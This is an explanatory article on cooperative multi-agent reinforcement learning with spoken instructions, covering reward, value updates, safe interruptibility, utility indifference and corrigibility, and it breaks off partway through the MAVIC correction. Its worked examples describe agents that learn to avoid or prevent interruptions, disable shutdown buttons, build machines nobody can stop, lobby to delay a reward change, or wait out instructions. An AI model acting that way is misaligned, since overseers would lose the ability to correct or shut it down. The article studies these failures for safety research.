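# Natural-language instructions and the learned objectives of multi-agent policies: compliance and its cost to the task

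## What it means for an instruction to override a learned policy

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents or robots to do a job together by trial and error. A program scores the outcome of each attempt, and over thousands of attempts the behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. This training aims at one long-term objective, the base task. People working alongside the agents will sometimes need something else from them at short notice, and the easiest way to ask is in ordinary words. The practical questions are whether the agents do what the person asked and how much the base task suffers when they do.

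Three agents are making a salad in a simulated kitchen, a grid of seven by seven cells. One is fetching a plate, another is chopping lettuce at the right-hand cutting board, and the third is carrying a tomato to the left-hand one. A person then says, "don't use the left cutting board". Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (*Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) gave this instruction, among others, to agents in a similar kitchen where the tasks also included blending and baking. The kitchen is a variant of the video game Overcooked and a common test for agent teams. *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) describes its rules in detail, and the experiments in *ToMacVF* (2025), a later training method, use three of its maps.

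The agent with the tomato was heading for the left board because training had rewarded that behavior. What the instruction must override depends on how the agent learned it.

### Reward, return and value estimates

In Xiao and colleagues' kitchen task, the team receives a reward of 10 points for chopping a vegetable and 200 for delivering a salad of lettuce, tomato and onion. It loses 5 points for delivering anything else and 0.1 for every time step. An attempt, called an episode, ends with the right delivery or after 200 steps. A team that chops all three vegetables and delivers the salad in 50 steps gets 30 + 200 − 5 = 225 points, and a team that stands still for the whole episode gets −20. The agents aren't given the recipe, but they learn it because other sequences of actions earn little reward.

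A policy is the learned rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. Most methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When a salad is twenty steps from delivery, the 200 points for it count for about 164 now if γ = 0.99, but only about 24 if γ = 0.9, which gives the agents much less incentive to work towards them.

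The big reward comes at the very end, though, and the agents have to choose at every step. Learning methods bridge the gap with a value estimate, an agent's learned prediction of the reward still to come from its present situation. After each step the method compares the old prediction with a better informed one, made up of the reward just received plus the prediction for the next situation, and moves the old one part of the way towards it:

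V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the present situation, s′ the next one, r the reward received in between, and α (alpha) the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the difference in brackets the TD error, short for temporal difference. Suppose the agent at the right-hand board predicts 100 points, finishes chopping its lettuce (10 points, less 0.1 for the step) and then predicts 120. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1:

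target: 9.9 + 0.99 × 120 = 128.7  
new estimate: 100 + 0.1 × (128.7 − 100) = 102.87

Correcting one prediction using another is called bootstrapping. Over many episodes, it carries the value of a delivered salad back through plating, chopping and carrying, until walking towards a cutting board with a tomato in hand has a high estimated value, even though the walk itself earns no reward. Errors in the estimate for s′ also spread to the estimate for s. An instruction that arrives between s and s′ changes the value of s′, and the standard update does not account for this.

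### Several agents, each with a partial view

An agent in this kitchen sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it. The usual formal description of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a true state, which each agent may see only partly. At every step, all the agents act at the same time, each choosing its action from its own history of observations and actions. Their joint action moves the world to a new state, and the team receives a single shared reward. A solution is a set of policies, one for each agent, and the best solution has the highest expected return.

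There are too many possible sets of policies to find the best one by trying them all. Amato counts the joint policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each, over histories of ten steps, and gets a number with more than 23 million digits. Learning methods therefore produce good policies that may not be the best.

Training algorithms may use more information than the agents will have afterwards. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm learns in a simulator where it can read every agent's observations and actions, but each agent later acts on its own observations alone. This suits methods with an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value estimate used to grade the actor's choices). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use all the agents' observations and actions because the agents do not use the critic once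 training is over.

Independent learners train without central information, and each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are also learning, the environment keeps changing, and a method such as Q-learning, which provably converges for a single agent under mild conditions, may never converge. But Amato cautions that central information does not always help, since centralised critics often perform about as well as independent ones, and sometimes worse.

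Much depends on how closely the agents must cooperate. Xiao and colleagues found that independent learners did well in the open version of the kitchen, where most of the work splits into separate errands. They did badly at Box Pushing, where two robots earn 300 points for pushing a big box to its goal together, or 20 for a small box, which one robot can push alone. The team loses 10 points if one robot tries to push the big box alone. With its limited view, each robot had trouble working out that a penalty came from its partner pushing alone, and the pair settled for small boxes.

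### Actions that take time

Walking to a cutting board takes several steps, and choosing an action at each one makes learning slow. A macro-action lasts many time steps, such as "fetch the lettuce", and the policy chooses it as one unit. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014), an early account of macro-actions for teams, starts from the fact that robots come with ready-made controllers, such as one that drives to a waypoint. If all the robots had to choose at the same time, the quick ones would have to wait for the slowest. With macro-actions, each robot chooses again when its own action ends, and the team has to coordinate only at those moments.

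A macro-action has a starting condition, a low-level rule for the steps in between, and an ending condition. In the kitchen, Get-Lettuce sends the agent to where it last observed the lettuce. It ends when the agent picks up the lettuce, or earlier if a teammate has it, the agent is already holding something else, another agent blocks the path, or the lettuce is in neither of the places where the agent looks. The update keeps its form, except that the reward r becomes the discounted sum of the rewards collected along the way and γ becomes γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps the macro-action took. With γ = 0.99, a six-step walk therefore gives a reward of about −0.59 points and multiplies the next estimate by 0.94.

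Macro-actions helped considerably in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues. Agents that chose single steps learned nothing useful in Box Pushing and performed poorly in the kitchen, where teams with macro-actions learned to make the salad.

None of those ending conditions involves a human, though. An agent two steps into a six-step walk to the left board would complete the walk, put its tomato on the board and only then choose again. Lin and colleagues therefore add a rule: when an instruction arrives or expires, every macro-action in progress stops and all the agents choose anew. An instruction that arrives while agents are acting and stops or changes what they are doing is an interruption. (Whether learners come to avoid interruptions, the problem of safe interruptibility, is an older question with a theory of its own.)

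Lin and colleagues group equivalent instructions into classes, so "get me a tomato" and "please grab a tomato" belong to the same class. An empty class covers times when nobody has given an instruction. The class currently in force is called the instruction context. Each agent receives this context along with its observations, and each context has its own reward function, so the same policy can behave differently with and without an instruction.

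### Four kinds of instruction

People ask for different things, and the requests pull against the base task to very different degrees.

A person may ask for a different sub-task, such as "get me the lettuce" or, in Box Pushing, "go to small boxes". This usually conflicts with the base task, since it takes an agent away from what its policy rated highest. The severity of the conflict depends on the timing and the task. If the agent was about to fetch the lettuce anyway, the detour may add a few steps. If two robots have to push small boxes, they give up 300 points for boxes worth 20 each. A direct command such as "move left" is the smallest request of this kind because it replaces only one step.

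A prohibition leaves the goal unchanged but rules out some ways to reach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes explicit goals ("go to the door on the far side of the room") from constraints on policies ("avoid the scorpion"). A prohibition conflicts with the base task only if the best policy would have used the forbidden thing, and even then the loss varies greatly. Chopping takes three steps per vegetable, so three vegetables take six steps on two boards and nine on one. Counting chopping time alone, a ban on the left board therefore delays the salad team by three steps, which loses it 0.3 points plus about 3% of the discounted delivery reward at γ = 0.99. The instruction "Don't get the tomato" makes the whole 200 points unattainable while it is in force.

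In a team, a ban on one agent can also make another agent's work useless. If a person forbids just one of the two robots to push the big box, neither can earn the 300 points.

Reordering keeps the same tasks but changes their sequence. In a warehouse test used by both Xiao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, a robot arm finds tools and mobile robots take them to people at work. In the original scoring, a correct tool earns 100 points and a late one loses 20. An instruction such as "get me tool 2" can change which tool should come next. Lin and colleagues report that when instructions only rearrange existing rewards, obedience stays aligned with the base task and even simple training methods do well. A change in the middle of an episode is harder, since a robot may already be carrying the wrong tool. "Get me tool 2" and "get me the lettuce" have the same grammatical form, and you can tell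 only from the reward that the first rearranges the job while the second interrupts it.

Instructions about style ask for the same result in a particular manner, such as playing defensively or giving hints according to a certain convention. Cooperative tasks often have several equally good conventions, and the team fails only if its members follow different ones. Amato describes a method, instructRL, in which a human partner chooses the convention by naming it in plain language. In principle, an instruction that only chooses between equally good conventions does not reduce task performance. An instruction that asks for a weaker style than the best available conflicts with the base task, and reduces performance by the difference between the two styles.

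### Understanding an order and giving it priority

Suppose the agent puts its tomato on the left board despite being told not to. Training may never have linked the words "left cutting board" to the object on the grid, or the link may be sound but the policy still assigns a higher value to using the board. The two failures produce the same behavior but need different remedies.

Earlier research was mostly about the link, which the field calls grounding. Luketina and colleagues still described it as a significant research challenge in 2019. In the typical instruction-following problem in their survey, the instruction defined the task. An agent told to go to the red hat had no other task to finish, so the question of priority hardly came up.

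Pretrained language models have since made grounding easier, at least for a narrow set of instructions. Lin and colleagues passed each instruction through BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and left BERT unchanged during training. They tested three phrasings that the agents had never met, such as "i've got the right cutting board", and measured compliance of 99% or more on each. When given impossible or irrelevant requests outside the kitchen's vocabulary, such as "fly", the agents mostly fell back on the same macro-action. Lin and colleagues describe their subject as "control-level consistency, not language grounding", meaning whether an instruction takes priority over the learned policy. This is also the main issue for trained teams that have their own objective.

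Including an instruction in a policy's input does not make the policy follow it. If the reward does not depend on obedience, the best policy ignores the instruction. Designers have to give the instruction priority by rewarding obedience, penalizing disobedience, blocking forbidden actions or handing control to another policy. Rewards and penalties are the easiest to add, but a larger task reward can outweigh them. For example, a 50-point penalty will not keep a robot away from a box worth 300 points.

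### Compliance, base-task return and two sorts of loss

Instruction compliance is the share of instructions that the agents carry out. Base-task return is the total reward they earn on the base task. Lin and colleagues measure compliance while instructions arrive at random intervals, and they measure base-task return when there are no instructions.

Compliance and task return must be measured together to show whether following instructions has made a team worse at its task, because a useless team can do well on either measure alone. Agents that never move obey every prohibition, but in the salad kitchen they end each episode with a score of −20. Agents that ignore people altogether can earn the full return. They may also comply with some instructions by doing what they would have done anyway, so compliance is most informative when compared with that of agents that never received the instruction.

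Some of that price comes with obedience itself. While an order stands, the agents may choose only among policies that obey it. The best of these cannot do better than the best of all policies, and when the order conflicts with the base task it does worse:

unavoidable loss = best return over all policies − best return over policies that obey

No training method can reduce this difference, and a person who gives the order has in effect accepted it. The difference can keep growing after the order ends. If the plate is in the wrong corner when a ban expires, the agents resume from a worse position, and the steps they need to recover add to the difference.

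Worse task performance in a run without instructions has no such justification. The agents are free to follow any policy, including the one they would have learned without human intervention, and they can tell from the empty instruction context that there is no instruction to follow. If they still perform worse than that policy would, the training is at fault.

The most obvious way to make agents follow instructions is to reward them according to the current instruction. Lin and colleagues did this, with a large penalty, such as 50 points, for touching a forbidden object. The agents followed 93% of instructions, but they also avoided the tomato and the left cutting board when no ban was in force, so they never finished the dish. Their base-task return without instructions was 3.6, compared with 152 for agents trained without instructions. Lin and colleagues attribute the collapse to cross-contamination,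 the mixing of value estimates from different instruction contexts.

A test without instructions isolates this sort of damage, because no instruction can account for any of the loss. It cannot detect inefficient obedience, as when an agent obeys the ban on the left board but wanders for thirty steps before joining the queue at the right one. That waste appears only in return measured while instructions are being given, where it is mixed with the loss that even the best obedient team would incur. Separating the two requires knowing how well that team would have done, which is hard to compute outside small test worlds.

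## Interrupting learners without teaching them to avoid interruption

A training method can make agents obedient but damage the policy they follow without instructions. Researchers studied a simpler form of this problem before anyone tested teams on instructions in ordinary language. In their models, a person presses a button, and a fixed policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, temporarily replaces the agent's own. The agent doesn't have to learn to obey, so the only concern is what it learns from the interruptions.

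*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so going out for a box earns 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors, even if the rain later stops for good. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the robot cannot distinguish the interruptions from the task. A more capable learner might disable the button that shuts it down.

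### One learner

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the environment. The designer specifies when an interruption may start, which substitute policy takes over, and the probability θ that an attempted interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the timing and substitute policy, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In the long run, safe interruptibility therefore prevents the avoidable kind of loss, where a team does worse at its base task even when no instruction is in force.

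In Orseau and Armstrong's theory, the designer sets the compliance rate θ, which is the probability that the button works. A button that always worked could keep the agent from ever trying some actions, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it. They prove that θ = 1 − c/log t rises slowly enough, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button works 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1,000,000.

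Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on a detail of bootstrapping. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each situation s. After the agent takes action a, earns r and arrives in s′, they move that estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)  
Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

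Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state the agent can stay put for 0.9 points or move to the second for 1 point. In the second it can earn another point, but there an operator sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, taking the full point at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying put forever is worth 1.8. Now suppose that the agent moves to the second state and the operator steps in. The best action there is worth 2 and the forced one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the targets for having moved are:

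Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2  
Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying put. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, and its policy is worth 1.8 instead of 2 once the interruptions stop. Q-learning never uses the forced action in its target, so its estimate remains at 2. A small change fixes Sarsa, which is to draw a′ from the agent's own policy, whatever action the operator forced.

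Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it learns to avoid interruption. Q-learning ignores interruptions and is off-policy, which means that it can learn the best policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of what the agent actually does, but a version that draws the next action in its update from its own policy is still on-policy and also ignores interruptions. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward without estimating values, such as evolutionary search, do learn to avoid interruption. Langlois and Everitt point out that ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because a learner that disregards every change to its actions will fail to learn that it is damaging its own motors.

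### Several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of two self-driving cars to show that a learner that is never interrupted can still learn to prevent the interruption of another. Adam's car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn as they drive, with a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the controls and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob never interrupts his own car. Bob's car learns to tailgate because this keeps Adam from braking, and the time it gains outweighs the penalty. Adam then doesn't dare to brake even when it snows and he needs to slow down.

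Adam's controls still work, and his car has done nothing to resist him. Bob's car learned to prevent the interruptions, although nobody ever interrupted it. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not help, because that only stops a car from learning about interruptions to its own actions, and Bob's car registers Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

The definition for one learner also breaks down here, because it refers to the best policy for the task. In a team the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning often fails to settle on any stable combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by what happens at each step of learning, and set two conditions. First, there must be some schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. Secondly, interruptions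 must not affect how an experience changes the value estimates:

P(Q_new | Q_old, s, a, θ) = P(Q_new | Q_old, s, a)

Here Q_old stands for all the agents' current estimates and Q_new for one agent's estimates after the update. Given the same state and action, the agent's update must have the same probability distribution whether the button never works or nearly always works. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single learner. Interruptions can still make the team visit some states more often than others, which may lead it to a worse outcome where several stable outcomes exist.

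Joint action learners satisfy both conditions. Each one observes what every agent did and keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions. Given the full combination, the reward and the next state don't depend on why the agents acted as they did. A car that learned this way would record "I kept my distance and Adam braked" separately from "I kept my distance and Adam drove on", and a change in how often Adam brakes would not alter either estimate. The update rule must also leave out forced actions, as Q-learning does but plain Sarsa does not. The drawback is the number of combinations to learn, which is 125 in every state for three agents with five actions each.

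Independent learners keep estimates only for their own actions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove with a small game that this isn't enough. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. An interruption forces A to play 0 and B to play 1.

Suppose both have learned to play 0, and each picks at random 20% of the time in order to explore, so that it plays 0 in 90% of rounds. A's estimate for playing 0 is then 0.9. The operator then presses both buttons in every round, with θ = 0.9 for each agent independently. B plays 0 only when its button fails and its own policy picks 0, which is 9% of the time. For A, playing 0 now earns 0.09 on average and playing 1 earns 0.91, so A comes to prefer 1. B still prefers 0, because A nearly always plays 0. Each agent has learned the best reply to the other's forced action. When the operator stops, A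 mostly plays 1 and B mostly plays 0, so they fail to match in most rounds, though they usually matched before the interruptions.

The proof needs only the fact that A's average reward for playing 0 depends on θ, which violates the second condition. The fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to have all of them discard the step if so. In the remaining steps, A's action 0 earns 0.9 for any value of θ. Bob's car would likewise learn nothing from the moments when Adam brakes, and would have no incentive to tailgate.

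Discarding steps is safe only because, in this model, the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and is made before the outcome is known. If a person removed all the steps that led to a certain state, perhaps because that state alarmed them, the agents would learn that it can't be reached. The method also discards more data as the team grows. If each agent is interrupted 10% of the time, independently of the others, a team of three keeps 73% of its steps and a team of ten keeps 35%. A more serious problem for instructions in language is that the discarded steps are the ones that show how to carry out an instruction. This doesn't matter when the substitute policy is "brake", which the designer supplies, but an agent that has to learn to fetch lettuce on request needs that experience.

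All these theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. El Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state and that the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each state and action. The salad kitchen violates these last two assumptions, since its agents see a five-by-five patch and use neural networks. Unlike table entries, a network's estimates share parameters, so what it learns during an interruption can spread to situations without one. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same group, added an adversary who creates dangerous situations, so the designer has to trade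 the chance of ending up with the best policy against the chance that the agent escapes the danger.

### Compensating for a change of reward

So far the operator has only overridden actions, and the reward has stayed the same. An instruction such as "go to small boxes", by contrast, replaces the reward function R with another, R′, during training. An agent that can predict this change gains by causing the instruction if it expects more reward under R′ than under R, and by preventing it if it expects less.

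The proposed remedy is to pay the agent the difference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. The AI has every reason to seize the detonator, unless it is somehow indifferent to the explosion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked out a version for a change of reward, which they call seamless transition. At the switch, the agent receives a single corrective reward:

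C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have expected to earn under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it now expects to earn under the new one. Suppose a robot on its way to a big box expects another 250 points, and would expect only 40 after the instruction "go to small boxes". When the instruction arrives, it receives C = 250 − 40 = 210. Its expected total is then 40 + 210 = 250, the same as before. If it instead expected 400 under the new reward, C would be −150 and the total would again be 250.

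The table compares three things the robot might do before the instruction arrives.

| Before the instruction, the robot… | V*(R) | V(R′) | C | V(R′) + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads for the big box | 250 | 40 | 210 | 250 |
| makes a 5-point detour to provoke the instruction | 245 | 40 | 205 | 245 |
| waits near the small boxes | 230 | 60 | 170 | 230 |

The last column always equals V*(R), so the robot chooses as though R would last forever and heads for the big box. It also doesn't take a 5-point detour to stop the person from speaking, because that would leave it with 245 points under the old reward. After the switch, C is fixed, so the robot does best by pursuing only R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent's policy is optimal for R up to the switch and optimal for R′ from then on.

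Their example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. It loses a point whenever a random check finds that it has wrongly given or withheld a wristband, and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Since checks are rare, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per guest, against about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. If the robot receives a corrective reward when it switches jobs, future drink sales no longer affect what it does at the door.

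The same formula explains the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. An interruption changes the policy but leaves the reward alone, and Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the correction for Q-learning is then zero. For Sarsa it is the gap between the value of the action that the agent would have chosen and the value of the forced one. In the two-state example this adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to Sarsa's target of 1.5, which brings it up to Q-learning's 2. (MAVIC, the method that Lin and colleagues propose for instructed teams, also corrects the learning target at a switch.)

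The compensating reward C has to come from the agent's own predictions, even where they are wrong. If the designer used more accurate predictions, C would not match what the agent expects to lose, and the agent would again have a reason to seek or avoid the switch.

### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent will not sacrifice any performance on the base task to silence the person who instructs it or to keep hearing that person. If the shortest route to the big box goes through a puddle that would ruin the robot's microphone, and the microphone is of no use to the base task, the robot drives through the puddle.

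Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general form of this. They wanted an agent that shuts down at the press of a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, makes sure that any machines or programs it builds obey the button too, and otherwise does its normal job. They tried a correction of the same form as C. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it expects 100 points from the project, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would cost 1 of them. Suppose also that a shutdown scores 0 if the machines stop safely and −1,000 if they carry on:

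machines that obey: correction 99 − 0 = 99, total after a shutdown 0 + 99 = 99  
machines that don't: correction 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, total after a shutdown −1,000 + 1,100 = 100

The agent saves the 1 point and builds machines that nobody can stop. A larger penalty doesn't change its choice, because the correction grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly as its normal job demands until someone presses the button can't also spend effort on keeping the button working.

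They found a second fault, which is easier to avoid. Their correction gives the agent the reward it would expect given that nobody presses the button. If a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, it gains by building an arm that presses the button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only after heads and the correction is 10 points even when the coin lands tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke's C depends on the agent's actual situation at the switch, so an agent that has just seen tails gets no points from it.

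*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) responds most directly to the first fault, which it attributes partly to a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues place the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent makes no effort to protect it. In Holtman's model the reward function is part of the world, and the agent uses its current function to judge every future, including those in which the function has changed. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its current function, including the correction built into it.

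Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can also divert a tenth of its production into lobbying for the button to be pressed earlier or later. Without the correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any influence. With the correction, it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the button press and switched to electric cars, however much influence it had.

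The protection fails if the agent is offered enough, though. When a visitor offered petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. A 10,000-point penalty for altering its reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000 cars. More importantly for instructions, the agent guarded its reward function but not the button. If disabling the button also raised output by 1% for one step, disabling it became one of the agent's best options. Holtman concludes that designers must ensure that tampering with the button always leaves the agent worse off.

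A later result suggests that some such restriction is unavoidable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of problems that includes some where the agent can rewrite its own rewards. This is compatible with Holtman's proofs, which exclude worlds hostile enough to break the safety features.

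Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without losing reward, which removes the reason to spend effort on blocking one. The agent is then rewarded as though it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In a grid-world test, an agent heading for its target could meet two kinds of tile that sometimes triggered a shutdown, one an authorised channel and the other not, and it could press a button to disable either. Agents trained this way mostly behaved as intended, disabling only the unauthorised tile and accepting a shutdown from the authorised one. Standard actor-critic training almost never produced this behaviour, even with extra rewards for accepting. This matters here because many agent teams, including those of Xiao and colleagues, learn by actor-critic methods. Hudson also penalises the agent for creating machines or programs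 that resist updates, which deals with the building site as long as the designer can list the actions that create them.

One could also give the agent a reason to let people correct it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent benefits from preserving people's ability to correct it if it is uncertain of its objective and correctly regards them as the source of that objective. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent would still resist correction of mistakes in how it learns what people want. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, asking only for agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances and setting aside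 the repair and preservation of safety measures.

Indifference also removes any reason to prepare. In the table, waiting near the small boxes would earn the robot 60 points under the instruction instead of 40, but it heads for the big box even if it knows that the instruction is coming. Whether preparing is worthwhile depends on how likely the instruction is. If it arrives with probability p, and points count under whichever reward is then in force, the two choices are worth:

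heading for the big box: 40p + 250(1 − p)  
waiting near the small boxes: 60p + 230(1 − p)

The indifferent robot never waits, even when p is above one half and waiting is better. The designer can't simply leave out C to make the robot prepare. The robot would then count the 60 points, but it would earn 230 if the person kept quiet, so it would have a reason to keep the person quiet. Orseau and Armstrong raise the same difficulty with a robot that someone switches off every night at two o'clock. People would want the robot to finish or secure its work beforehand, which Orseau and Armstrong suggest may require a completely different solution.

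## How rewarding obedience distorts learning, and the MAVIC correction

Agents rewarded for obeying tend to guard against instructions that nobody has given, which is the opposite fault from that of an indifferent robot, which never prepares for an instruction. Lin and colleagues explain how this happens, and their method, MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance), removes the effect by changing the learning target whenever an instruction begins or ends.

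### Instructions as part of the situation

Lin and colleagues model the instructed team as a single decision problem. A situation is a pair (s, c), where s is the state of the kitchen and c is the instruction context. The agents' actions move the kitchen from s to s′ as before, and the next context c′ has probability P(c′ | c, h, a). This probability may depend on the history h and the agents' joint action a, so the agents can influence what the person says. The reward for the step is R_c(s, a, s′), where c is the context at the start of the step.

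In the kitchen, R_c is the ordinary task rewards plus a compliance term, which is 0 if the agent's chosen macro-action satisfies the instruction and −50 if the macro-action violates it. The designer lists which macro-actions count as obeying a request such as "chop" and which count as disobeying a ban. The penalty applies only to the agent that received the instruction, and only once per choice, however many steps the macro-action takes.

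During training, a program issues instructions at random in place of a person. Each episode begins in the empty context. Then, with a set probability, the program randomly picks an instruction class and one of its phrasings (such as "skip the left cutting board") and interrupts all the agents.

### How a ban changes the value of the base task

Suppose there is only one instruction, c, and it arrives with probability β (beta) at each decision. An agent with no instruction then finds itself in (s′, c) in a fraction β of cases and in (s′, ∅) in the rest, where ∅ is the empty context. Because of bootstrapping, its estimate settles on the average of the two:

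V(s, ∅) = E[ R_∅ + γ ( β V(s′, c) + (1 − β) V(s′, ∅) ) ]

E stands for the expected value. The value of a situation without an instruction now depends on how well the agent would do under one. Lin and colleagues call this cross-contamination.

A small example shows how this can reverse a choice. An agent with a tomato can go to the left-hand board, which is free (action A), or to the right-hand one, where it has to queue (action B). No reward is due on the way, and γ = 0.9. Going left leads to a situation worth 100 points if there is no instruction. If a ban on the left board arrives, the same situation is worth −50, because the agent hasn't yet learned to obey and will incur penalties. Going right leads to 80 points without the ban and 40 with it, since the whole team then has to share one board. With a 20% chance of the ban, the estimates are:

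A: 0.9 × (0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 100) = 63  
B: 0.9 × (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80) = 64.8

The agent goes right, although nobody has banned the left board. Counting only the task, A is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and B is worth 72.

Action A is worth 20 points more than the other action without the ban and 90 points less with it. If β is the chance of the ban, the agent prefers A only if 20 × (1 − β) is greater than 90 × β, that is, if β is below 20/110, or about 18%. An instruction that lowered the value of both actions by the same amount would not change the choice. If a heavier penalty doubled A's deficit to 180 points, the agent would stop preferring A once β reached 10%.

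A light penalty lets agents earn more reward by disobeying, while a heavy one makes them avoid the forbidden object even when it is allowed. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this in Box Pushing with the single instruction "do not push any boxes", finding no combination of penalty and arrival probability that gave both high compliance and a high base-task return. Making instructions rarer helps only to a limited extent, because the chance of receiving one accumulates over an episode. If an instruction arrives at 5% of decisions, the chance of at least one in ten decisions is 40%.

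Contamination also runs in the other direction, from the base task into the instruction. Suppose two robots beside the big box hear "go to small boxes". While the instruction stands, leaving is worth 20 points to them and staying is worth −30. If it expires at the next decision, they are better off having stayed, with 250 points against 150. With a 50% chance of expiry, the estimates made under the instruction are:

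leave: 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 150) = 76.5  
stay: 0.9 × (0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 250) = 99

The robots stay where they are and wait for the instruction to lapse. Leaving is worth 18 and staying is worth −27 when judged by the instruction alone.

### Is the naive estimate wrong?

The naive estimates are correct in one sense. If the ban arrives 20% of the time and the agent will incur the penalty, B earns more on average than A. The learner has solved the problem it was given, but whether that was the right problem depends on what the 50 points represent. If using the board at the wrong moment would injure someone, an agent should avoid it whenever a ban is likely. In the kitchen, however, the penalty exists only to teach obedience, and an agent that obeys never incurs it. Lin and colleagues want agents that neither change their behaviour in anticipation of an instruction nor ignore an instruction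 because others are more common.

The figure of −50 also depends on how the agent currently behaves. Once it has learned to walk away from the left board when the ban arrives, the same situation might be worth 35 points under the ban. A would then score 0.9 × (0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 100) = 78.3, well ahead of B. The distortion is therefore worst early in training, before the agents obey. But an agent that has learned to avoid the left board seldom returns to discover that its estimate is out of date. This may partly explain why the naive kitchen team never recovered, even though it learned to follow most of its instructions.

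### The correction

When the context changes from c to c′, MAVIC adds a correction to the reward:

γ V(s′, c) − γ V(s′, c′)

The first part is what the next situation would have been worth if the old context had continued, and the second is what it is worth under the new one. The ordinary update then adds γ V(s′, c′) as usual, and the incoming value cancels:

R_c + [ γ V(s′, c) − γ V(s′, c′) ] + γ V(s′, c′) = R_c + γ V(s′, c)

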